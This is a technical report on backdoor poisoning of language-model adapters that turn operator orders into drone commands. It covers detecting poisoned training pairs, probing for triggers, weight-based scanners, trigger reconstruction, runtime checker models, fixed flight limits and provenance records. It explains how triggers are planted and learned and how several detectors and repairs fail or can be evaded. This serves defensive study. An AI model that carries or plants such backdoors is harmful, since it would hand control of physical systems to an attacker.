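False positives matter less if a person reviews the flagged pairs. At ten seconds each, one person could read the roughly 262 pairs flagged at a 2% false positive rate in about 45 minutes, compared with 33 hours for the whole training set. Even if nine in ten flagged pairs are clean, the detector can save a lot of work, provided that the reader can recognise a bad pair.

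### The two or three pairs that remain

A detector with 90% recall misses two or three of the 25 poisoned pairs. If someone reading the flagged pairs notices that the poisoned ones all mention a grey barn, a text search for that phrase will find the rest. This won't work if the trigger isn't a phrase or the person can't identify it.

The remaining pairs might not be enough for a backdoor. In one test by Wu and colleagues, GraCeFul missed 43 of 340 poisoned examples, and the attack success rate still fell to zero. But they counted only exact matches with the attacker's output, so they could have missed weaker effects. In Lelle's larger model, even five poisoned examples had some effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that architecture, training method and pattern size all affect how image classifiers learn from a few such examples.

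Removing pairs from the file doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. Thota and Nilizadeh tried reversing the training on the flagged examples, which took 14 minutes and removed the bad behaviour in 85% of cases. Retraining without the poisoned examples took 18 minutes and removed all of it, so retraining is the better choice for a small LoRA adapter.

### What deletion can cost

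Detectors flag pairs because they are unusual, so false flags are likely to fall on rare orders. If 240 false flags fell evenly across the Essex actions, each action would lose 2% of its pairs, which would hardly affect the model. But if they fell mostly on rare orders, an emergency action with 120 training pairs could lose most of them. Such an action would make up only 1% of the data, so even if the model got every one of those orders wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of the Essex test.

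*TraceGuard* (2026) warns that filtering may remove more examples from some sources than from others. If one operator uses regional expressions that no one else uses, a detector might flag most of that operator's orders. Deleting them would make the model worse at interpreting that operator's orders.

*SAGE* (2026) points out that over-filtering is a particular problem for detectors that start with no examples known to be clean. Other detectors compare the suspect data with a verified set, which ranges from 100 examples to 20% of the training data. For one detector of poisoned images, accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank from 20% towards 0.5%. Command pairs are comparatively quick to verify. At the same reading speed, a person could check 100 in 17 minutes, and 20% of the Essex training set in under seven hours. The sample should deliberately include rare emergency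 orders, because a random 100 pairs would contain only about ten emergencies of any kind, leaving the detector little evidence that the unusual ones were genuine.

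## Testing the trained model and checking its commands in use

Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter for a drone gets its weights and a description of what it does, but not the command pairs it was trained on, so they can't read or filter those pairs. They can still test the model's answers, examine the weights, try to repair the adapter and check its commands in use.

Accuracy on ordinary test inputs reveals almost nothing about a backdoor, because those inputs don't contain the trigger. Lelle's clean classifier labelled 111 of 116 test messages correctly. One trained with 50 poisoned examples labelled 110 correctly, but its trigger worked every time. An adapter's publisher can run the same test before release and hold back any version that scores badly.

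### Probing with candidate phrases

Lelle's first detector puts candidate phrases in front of messages that the classifier should label as prompt injections. For each phrase p, let rₚ be the share of these messages that the classifier wrongly labels "benign". The detector calculates two statistics:

Gap = (highest rₚ) − (average rₚ)

Mean attack rate = average rₚ

A clean adapter scores close to zero on both the gap and the mean attack rate. A large gap means one phrase has an effect the others lack. A high mean attack rate means many phrases set off the attack, usually because the model has learned to respond to only part of the trigger.

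Lelle tested 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones and summarised the results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Four clean and 30 poisoned adapters make 120 pairs, so an AUC of 0.925 means that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 111 of them.

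The trigger was a citation of an RFC, a type of numbered internet standard. The last column shows how many poisoned adapters the detector found at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones:

| Phrases tried | Statistic | AUC | Poisoned adapters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with five other RFC citations | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
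| 15, with no RFC citations | Gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | Mean attack rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Leaving the exact trigger off the list made no difference as long as the list contained something similar, because the model had learned to respond to almost any RFC citation. The adapters that the detector missed had weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. With so few examples, the trigger itself worked only 31–56% of the time on average.

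The lack of false positives means little, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the same four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one in five chance of exceeding that score. In a later experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. The thresholds also classified adapters correctly for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but Lelle tested only one clean adapter for each.

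### If the user does not know the trigger

An AUC of about 0.92 is too optimistic for a user who has no idea what the trigger might be. Even without RFC citations, the 15 phrases included references to other technical standards, which partly activated the stronger backdoors. Lelle then tried a longer trigger made of common words, which worked 67–90% of the time in three poisoned adapters. When the list contained nothing similar to the trigger, the gaps for these adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap did not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean attack rate separated them better, at 0.8–1.9% for the poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one, but such small differences are easy to miss.

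Testers also can't easily predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. The small Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC", while Llama, trained on the same poisoned examples, learned to respond to the trigger's first word, "per". Two of the three poisoned Llama adapters responded 85–90% of the time to a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory". A drone model poisoned with the trigger "grey barn" might respond to every barn, or to anything grey. A tester would then be more likely to find the backdoor by accident, but couldn't count on this happening.

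Drone operators have an advantage because a trigger matters to them only if it appears in their own orders. They could list the sites, equipment and call signs they mention and test each one in ordinary orders. Testing 500 phrases in 20 orders each would take 10,000 tests, or under three hours at one second per test. The list would miss text that an attacker supplies from outside and triggers that combine several words.

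The tester would also need a different definition of a wrong answer. Lelle's classifier has only two possible answers, whereas a drone command has many fields. Some of those fields should change when the phrase is added. Adding "by the grey barn" to an order to hover should change the coordinates but not the action. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a drone command model.

### Examining the adapter's weights

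Lelle's second detector doesn't run the model, so it needs no guess about the trigger. An adapter adds a matrix BA to each weight matrix it changes, and the small Qwen model has 196 of these. For each one, with d rows and k columns, the detector calculates the typical size of an entry:

s = √(Σ (BA)ᵢⱼ² / (d × k))

It then takes the standard deviation of the 196 values, which shows how unevenly training changed the model. The standard deviation was between 1.024 and 1.052 ten-thousandths in the clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 in the poisoned ones, so the AUC was 1.000. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. It also detected every adapter that the probing had missed.

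On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.645. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, only 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter were in the right order. Each adapter starts from random numbers, and in the larger model these affected the statistic more than the poison did. Poisoning raised the statistic's average by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

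The thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A user would therefore have to train several clean adapters with the same base model and rank to know what is normal, and someone who can do that for a drone task would have little need to download an adapter.

A website that distributes adapters could do this work once for each base model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier uses 20 numbers from a single layer of the model. It made no mistakes with any of the three base models when tested on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters that it had not seen.

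However, the poisoned adapters in the training and test sets had the same two triggers, so the result shows that the classifier recognises known attacks. A new attack might leave a different trace. The findings of the two studies also differ on what that trace is. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the changes was a weak sign on its own and that their concentration in a few directions was a stronger one, whereas Lelle found nearly the opposite. None of the clean adapters was for drone commands, so a clean drone adapter might also look abnormal.

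### Reconstructing the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. Another problem, noted in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), is that some words naturally favour the suspected output. "Magnificent" makes a review sound positive without any backdoor, and "touch down" should make a drone land.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. They give it only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, cuts them into candidate triggers and gives each candidate x a score:

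L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and D measures how likely its normal answer still is. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model ignores the request and switches to a narrow set of answers. The Greek letters are fixed weights. The scanner then runs the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

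It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

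The scanner would need changes for drone commands. To find triggers that produce a fixed output, it measures how similar the model's answers to different prompts are and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this similarity by more than 0.5. But JSON commands are already similar because they share field names and punctuation. If their normal similarity were 0.7 out of a maximum of 1, even a trigger that made every command identical would raise it by only 0.3. Comparing only the action field would probably work better.

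BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to the end of clean prompts, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains. If one token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation may be the attacker's. BAIT's developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it found 92% of the backdoored ones in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. BAIT might also wrongly flag a clean command model, since an opening brace always leads to the same first field name.

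Triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of bad weather, are harder to reconstruct than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the triggering meaning from a known bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The Microsoft method may have little material to analyse in such cases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) let a model with a meaning-based backdoor generate 512 texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor.

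Their own method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in those prompts. They then gave both models 5,180 other prompts and looked for the largest differences. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger scored 0.5 to 33 above, so a tester who came close to the trigger would only sometimes notice.

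A drone operator could use past orders as the ordinary prompts. As with the statistical detectors, rare but legitimate orders might then also get high scores, so someone would have to read the highest-scoring orders.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

Further training on clean data is the simplest repair. It gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but a small amount can have almost no effect. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tried it on mathematics adapters with five kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The average attack success rate went from 77% to 78% on one base model, from 74% to 73% on another, and from 78% to 79% on a third.

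The training was short, taking only 49 seconds on one of the models, so longer training might still work. But it failed because clean mathematics problems contain neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. The same would be true of clean drone orders that never mention the grey barn. Adding many barn orders with correct commands should work better, but a tester would only think to do this if they already suspected that barns were involved.

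LoRA-Patch leaves both the base model and the adapter unchanged and corrects the model's internal state while it runs. It relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal state for harmful requests and for harmless ones:

r = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

Huo and colleagues found that backdoored adapters had shifted this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter had. The patch pushes the state h in each of the last eight layers back towards refusal:

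h_new = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. Building the patch took about 15 seconds on one model and didn't require knowing the trigger.

| Base model | Attack success, mathematics adapters | Attack success, general-knowledge adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% before, 39% after | 74% before, 42% after |
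| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% before, 40% after | 75% before, 60% after |
| Mistral-7B | 78% before, 50% after | 79% before, 71% after |

Accuracy on mathematics fell by only one to two percentage points, but the patch left many attacks working and was much less effective on the general-knowledge task. When the attacker trained the adapter to keep the refusal direction in place, the average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 21.5%. Some of the improvement may not come from disabling the trigger, because pushing a model towards refusal should make it refuse more harmful requests in general.

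For a drone, the more basic problem is that landing isn't a harmful request. A backdoor that turns "hover" into "land" may leave the refusal direction unchanged, and pushing the model towards refusal wouldn't turn the landing back into a hover. A drone version would need a different direction, perhaps one that separates landing orders from other orders, and nobody seems to have tried this. Given these results, an operator with good reason to suspect an adapter should replace it instead of repairing it, since training a new one on trusted command pairs takes little compute.

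### A second model that checks each command

Tests before deployment can miss a backdoor, so the operator can also check commands as the model produces them. Xie and Wei-Kocsis put a second language model, Llama-3-8B, between their poisoned model and the robot car. This second model received the user's instruction and the proposed JSON, and checked whether they matched. If they didn't, the system blocked the command and issued a warning.

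The checker cut the average attack success rate from 83% to about 20%, so roughly a quarter of the attacks that would have worked still got through. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the checker seldom blocked good commands, though Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't give the figure. The checker needed no knowledge of the trigger because it looked for contradictions between the instruction and the command. It would be less useful for fields that the instruction leaves open, as is the same comparison on training records.

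The check raised the delay between instruction and movement from under 1 second to 8–9 seconds. A car can wait, but a drone that is already flying covers a distance equal to its speed times the delay:

- at 5 metres per second, 40–45 metres
- at 25 metres per second, the top of the range in the Essex dataset, 200–225 metres

These distances matter most for an order such as "stop" when an obstacle is ahead. A multirotor could hover while it waits, using some battery, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving.

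The delay depends partly on hardware and software. In Ramos Silva and Burke's experiments, one turn of a language model took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, so a faster checker might add only a second or two. Switching to a smaller model may not work, because models with about 3 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts in preliminary tests by Xie and Wei-Kocsis.

Another option is to let some commands start before the check finishes. If the drone flies towards a survey area at 5 metres per second and the checker rejects the command after 8 seconds, the drone has to fly back 40 metres. That is acceptable in open sky, but starting a wrong command to land or cut the motors is not, so those commands would have to wait for the check. An urgent stop is better handled by a switch on the operator's controller that bypasses both models. Without the switch, a backdoored model could fail to carry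 out the order to stop, and the check would delay the stop even with a clean model.

### Checking before take-off

A delay of 8–9 seconds hardly matters while the drone is on the ground. If an operator gives all the orders for a mission in advance, the command model can turn them into a complete plan, and the checker can review it before the motors start. At 9 seconds per command, a plan of 20 commands would take about three minutes. There would also be time to replay the plan in a simulator and show a person the route on a map, where a flight to the wrong field is easier to spot than in a line of JSON.

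The drone then has to fly the plan that passed the check. If the command model generates the commands again in the air, the earlier check doesn't cover the new ones. Storing the approved commands and sending those to the autopilot avoids this problem. It also prevents a trigger that appears during the flight from changing the commands, because the model is no longer running.

But operators often need to change the plan in flight. They could generate and check commands for likely changes in advance, such as "hold here", "climb 20 metres" and "return to base". During the flight, ordinary software could look up these commands without calling either model, so only unexpected orders would need the slow check.

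This doesn't work for vision-language-action models, because their output depends on camera images during the flight and there is no finished list of movements to inspect before take-off. Simulated flights can test such a model, but if an object triggers the backdoor, they will reveal it only if the simulation includes that object or something like it.

### What fixed limits stop

Fixed limits are much faster than a second model. Ramos Silva and Burke's server checked commands in about a tenth of a millisecond, in which a drone at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 millimetres. A basic set of limits accepts a command if

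h_min ≤ h ≤ h_max, v ≤ v_max, and the destination is inside the permitted area

where h is the altitude and v the speed. The operator's instruction doesn't appear anywhere in this rule. It can therefore stop a command that would be wrong in any situation, but not one that is wrong only because the operator asked for something else. Limits of this sort would not have stopped the forced left turn on the robot car.

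The table compares fixed limits with a second model for six invented cases. The entries follow from the information each check uses, as nobody has tested these cases:

| Order | Poisoned command | Fixed limits | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 90 metres | Climb to 5,000 metres | Stop it | Should stop it |
| Inspect the pump station | Fly outside the permitted area | Stop it | Should stop it if it has a list of sites |
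| Inspect the pump station | Fly to the wrong field inside the area | Let it through | Should stop it if it has a list of sites |
| Hover | Land | Let it through | Should stop it |
| Return to base | Hover | Let it through | Should stop it, but the drone still doesn't return |
| Photograph the bridge | Approach at the lowest permitted altitude | Let it through | Probably lets it through |

Limits are more useful if the owner sets them for each flight. If a survey covers a square 200 metres across at altitudes of 60 to 80 metres, matching limits would block a destination 1.1 kilometres away, even one inside the area where the drone may normally fly. A minimum altitude above the tallest obstacle would also make a command 20 metres too low much less dangerous. The owner has to take these limits from the flight plan, because a poisoned model could generate limits that allow its own bad command.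 Tighter limits would also block more legitimate changes of plan.

Even very tight limits must normally allow an emergency landing. The owner could permit automatic landings only at listed sites and require the operator to press a button to allow any other. That would stop a backdoor from landing the drone beside the grey barn, but it would also delay a real emergency landing at an unlisted site until the operator responded.

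## Provenance of command data and models

A provenance record would show an adapter's user where the training data came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it, which the weights alone don't show. The record can't show that a command is right for its instruction. But once somebody has found one bad pair, they can use the record to find the other data and models that need checking or withdrawing.

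### Integrity, authenticity and truth

A command pair has integrity if nobody has changed it since a known time, such as when its author submitted it. It is authentic if it came from the person or program named as its source. It is true if the command correctly carries out the instruction. A digital signature is evidence of the pair's integrity and authenticity, but not of its truth.

To sign a pair with instruction x and command y, a contributor uses a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone can then check the signature σ with the matching public key:

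σ = Sign(private key, H(x, y))

Verify(public key, H(x, y), σ) = accept or reject

H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If someone changes "hover" to "land" after the contributor has signed, the hash changes and the check fails.

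If an authorised labeller pairs "Hover by the grey barn" with a landing command and signs the pair, the check succeeds, because the labeller did write it and nobody has altered it since. Neither formula covers whether a command is correct, so stronger cryptography wouldn't expose the false pair. The check would also succeed if a thief signed the pair with the labeller's stolen key, though the pair would then be inauthentic as well as false.

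### A record for one command pair

The table follows that pair from its origin to a drone. All the entries are invented.

| Step | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Batch 212 from a supplier of synthetic data |
| Generating model and prompt | The model's name and version, its settings and the full prompt |
| Edit | Labeller 7 changed the action from "hover" to "land" on 3 March |
| Review | Reviewer 2 approved the pair on 5 March |
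| Hash | The SHA-256 hash of the pair before and after the edit |
| Dataset version | Version 3, with the hashes of all its pairs |
| Training run | Run 18, with the dataset version, base model, settings and random seed |
| Adapter | The hash of the finished file and a list of the drones that carry it |

Whoever adds an entry to the provenance record signs it. The entry for the edit is the most useful one here, because someone who saw only the finished file would probably think the supplier's model had written the landing command.

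The hashes for the 12,033 Essex training pairs would take up only about 385 kilobytes. The team can also combine them into a Merkle tree by hashing them two at a time, then hashing the results two at a time, until one hash remains. If the team signs that final hash, any later change to the dataset can be detected, and 14 hashes are enough to prove that a particular pair was in the signed dataset.

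A hash can also identify data without revealing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends this for sensitive datasets. But drone orders are short and predictable, so someone could hash thousands of likely orders and look for matches, unless the team adds a secret random value to each pair before hashing it.

### Withdrawing a bad contribution

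Suppose a drone lands beside the grey barn when it should have hovered, and the team finds the pair responsible. The record lets them work outwards from it:

1. The edit entry leads to labeller 7.
2. A search for labeller 7's signature finds 40 other edited pairs.
3. The hashes of those pairs appear in versions 3 and 4 of the dataset.
4. Three training runs used those versions and produced three adapters.
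5. The adapter entries list the drones to update.

The second step can also find the few poisoned pairs that a statistical detector misses. If all the poisoned pairs came from one labeller, finding one leads to the others, even if they look normal. This fails if the attacker used several identities.

The team also needs a way to find the pair that caused the bad landing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. In this example, a text search for "grey barn" might be enough.

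The search should also cover any newer adapters the team built from these three and any training pairs it generated with them, because those need withdrawing too. The record shows which models were exposed to the bad pairs, but not which of them learned the behaviour. Retraining a small adapter takes so little time that replacing all of them would usually be easier than finding out which ones did.

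Federated fine-tuning makes it harder to remove a compromised drone's influence from a model. The server never receives the training pairs, so it can record only which drones contributed to each round. Because each round builds on the one before, the operators would have to go back to the adapter from before the drone's first bad update and repeat the later rounds without that drone.

### What official guidance recommends

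The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a record much like the one above, with a signature on the original data, a signature on each revision from whoever made it, and an append-only ledger of the history, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. It also says an organisation should check the database's certificate each time it starts a training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

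The agencies quote a warning that signed metadata can't by itself establish whether content is "true", and they separately advise checking data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it. They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate would help after a discovery like the one at the barn, but a supplier could honestly certify a dataset whose poison nobody had noticed.

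Two other parts of the advice are poorly suited to backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but this made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues later tested. They also treat sudden, large changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow changes as a sign that conditions have drifted. A backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

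NIST recommends provenance records and integrity checks alongside filtering, and advises designers to treat models as untrusted components so that a bad output can do less harm. It also lists some real poisoning incidents, which are missing from the military literature. They involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, outsiders sent material to a system that kept learning from it. A fleet that regularly retrains its command model on new orders is more like these systems than a fleet whose model was trained once on a fixed file, so it has more need to record who sent each order.

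Newer guidance mostly concerns bills of materials, which are lists of the parts in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such lists for AI systems. TechInformed reports that the elements fall into seven groups, one of which covers datasets. SecurityWeek quotes the issuing agencies as stating that the elements "are not mandatory". In July, CISA and its partners updated their advice for software in general in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). None of this guidance is specific to drones, and as of December 2026 no drone regulation appears to require a provenance record for command data.

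### Signed models and bills of materials

A publisher can sign an adapter the same way as a command pair, by hashing the file and signing the hash. An operator who checks the signature will notice if someone has swapped or altered the file in transit. The signature does not protect against a publisher who trained the adapter on poisoned pairs, since that publisher would sign it too.

An operator could learn more from a bill of materials if the publisher filled it in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. They chose models with more than 100 downloads, about one in 30 of the site's models. Every bill had the required structure, but much of the AI-specific documentation, such as the models' limitations, was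 sparse or missing. The tool may have missed some information in free text, though an operator's own software would probably miss it too.

Even a complete bill of materials lists only what the publisher chose to declare. Some newer tools record evidence of provenance during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which hashes the datasets and signs the bill as the model trains, and AICert, which uses secure hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. These tools make it harder to fabricate a model's training history afterwards, but they would still record a poisoned pair as part of the approved dataset.

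### Signed messages and flight logs

Signing can also protect the link between the command model and the autopilot. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how version 2 of the protocol does this. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message, including a timestamp and this signature:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + link number + timestamp)

The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs, or if the timestamp is older than that of the previous message on the same link. An attacker without the key therefore can't forge an order or simply resend an old one.

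Unlike the signatures described earlier, this one uses the same 32-byte key at both ends. A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, but doesn't identify the sender. If a poisoned command model runs on a computer that holds the key, that computer will sign the wrong landing command and the autopilot will accept it.

Many drones may not use message signing. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot has signing switched off by default, and turning it on has no effect until the owner loads a key over USB. Even then, PX4 accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, such as collision warnings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (March 2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rated the lack of authentication by default as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Without signing, anyone who can reach the MAVLink connection can send the aircraft any message,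 including one that opens a command line on it, and so doesn't need to poison a model to attack it.

Message signatures don't help verify old flight logs. MAVLink's documentation recommends removing them before saving messages, so that an attacker can't collect large numbers of signatures to study. Even if they were kept, they would be weak evidence that a log is authentic, because anyone with the shared key could have forged them after the flight.

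A tamper-evident log needs its own protection, and a hash chain is a simple form of it. Each entry gets a value calculated from the entry and the value before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entry i)

If someone alters entry 40 of 1,000, c₄₀ and every later value change. Someone who controls the drone could recalculate the whole chain, so the drone should regularly send the latest value to a computer on the ground. Each value is only 32 bytes, and sending one every few seconds would protect most of the log even if the aircraft crashed or an enemy captured it. The chain can't prevent a compromised onboard computer from writing false entries.

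To make poisoning traceable, each log entry should contain the operator's order, the command and the hash of the adapter that produced it. An investigator could then work back from a bad landing to the adapter and then to its training pairs.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A dishonest publisher could list 12,033 clean pairs in the record and secretly train on 25 more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a trainer can convince someone else of the data that produced a model. One of the paper's checks uses the fact that a model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them. This check can give evidence that the publisher used the listed pairs, but it is much weaker at revealing extra pairs, which a poisoner would want to hide.

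*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records how a model is trained. At each step, the system stores a hash of the batch of examples and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. It then repeats a random selection of steps, usually 1%, to check that the recorded batch turns the earlier version of the model into the later one. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, a range that includes TinyLlama. With the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

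If the system repeats each step with probability p, and k steps contain unlisted examples, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In Lelle's runs with 25 poisoned examples, roughly 100 of the 200 training steps would have included one. Repeating 1% of the steps would give a checker about a 63% chance of catching a publisher who had hidden the poisoned examples, and repeating 5% would raise that to over 99%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at 1%, but for pretraining, which has far more steps. For a small adapter, it would be practical to repeat every step.

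Liu and Sharma didn't test LoRA fine-tuning, although their method should work with any training step that can be repeated exactly. A bigger concern is that the fast version depends on a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a determined adapter publisher.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this assumption. They show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proof times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA adapters, which would add between 56 and 104 minutes to a 200-step run. These times are surprisingly short, given that an earlier system needed up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million parameters, and they need independent confirmation.

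*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related method, ZkAudit, which could be useful when a supplier won't show its pairs. The supplier first commits to a fixed dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. An auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. For a drone model, the auditor might ask how many orders naming each site led to a landing. This would allow some of the checks that normally require access to the pairs, though the auditor would still have to work out which calculations to request.

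All these methods have trouble with a drone that keeps learning in flight, because nobody can list its training data beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this limitation in the procedure by Choi and colleagues. A record written step by step, like Liu and Sharma's, might suit such a drone better if it had enough spare computing power.

### Open robot datasets

Provenance is hardest to establish when anyone can contribute data. Bühler and Schutera report that the LeRobot community collection contained 481 datasets, with 22,900 episodes (about 48 per dataset) and 10.6 million frames. At a 1% poison rate, the roughly 230 poisoned episodes would fill about five average datasets, while three episodes would be a small part of one. An attacker wouldn't need a robot, because poisoned episodes can be made by altering existing ones, as Bühler and Schutera did.

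Hugging Face hosts these datasets and keeps a version history, so a user can specify an exact version. It also scans uploads for malware, which protects the computer that opens the files, and lets contributors sign their changes, which helps show who made them. A poisoned episode contains only ordinary video, text and numbers, so there is no malware for a scan to detect. There appears to be no published account of the site checking whether a robot's recorded movements match the instruction.

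Verifying contributors' identities would make it harder for someone to return under a new name after being caught, and would give investigators a person to question. But it would discourage hobbyists and students, whose varied homes and workshops are much of the reason for having such a collection, and it wouldn't stop a verified contributor from uploading false episodes or a thief from using a verified account. A lasting pseudonym with its own signing key would preserve most of the benefit for tracing, because maintainers can withdraw a contributor's episodes without knowing their legal name.

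If a few episodes are enough to poison a model, limiting each contributor's share of the data would achieve little, because even a 1% limit would allow over 200 episodes. NSA and its partners suggest a more promising approach for web data, which is to trust an image and its caption only if the two appear together on many different sites. A robotics team could adapt this by leaving out any instruction word that only one contributor uses. This would remove the made-up trigger word in the robot-arm experiment, along with some legitimate rare words. An attacker with several accounts could get around the rule, so it would work best where opening an account takes some effort. Nobody appears to have tested it on robot data.

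Reviewing the whole collection is also more practical than its size suggests. At 30 frames per second, its 10.6 million frames are about 98 hours of video, which one person could watch in two and a half working weeks. A hosting site could therefore stay open to everyone while a smaller group reviewed and signed a fixed version for people whose robots could hurt someone. Drone developers would do better to train on that version than on the latest uploads, even though it would always be somewhat out of date.
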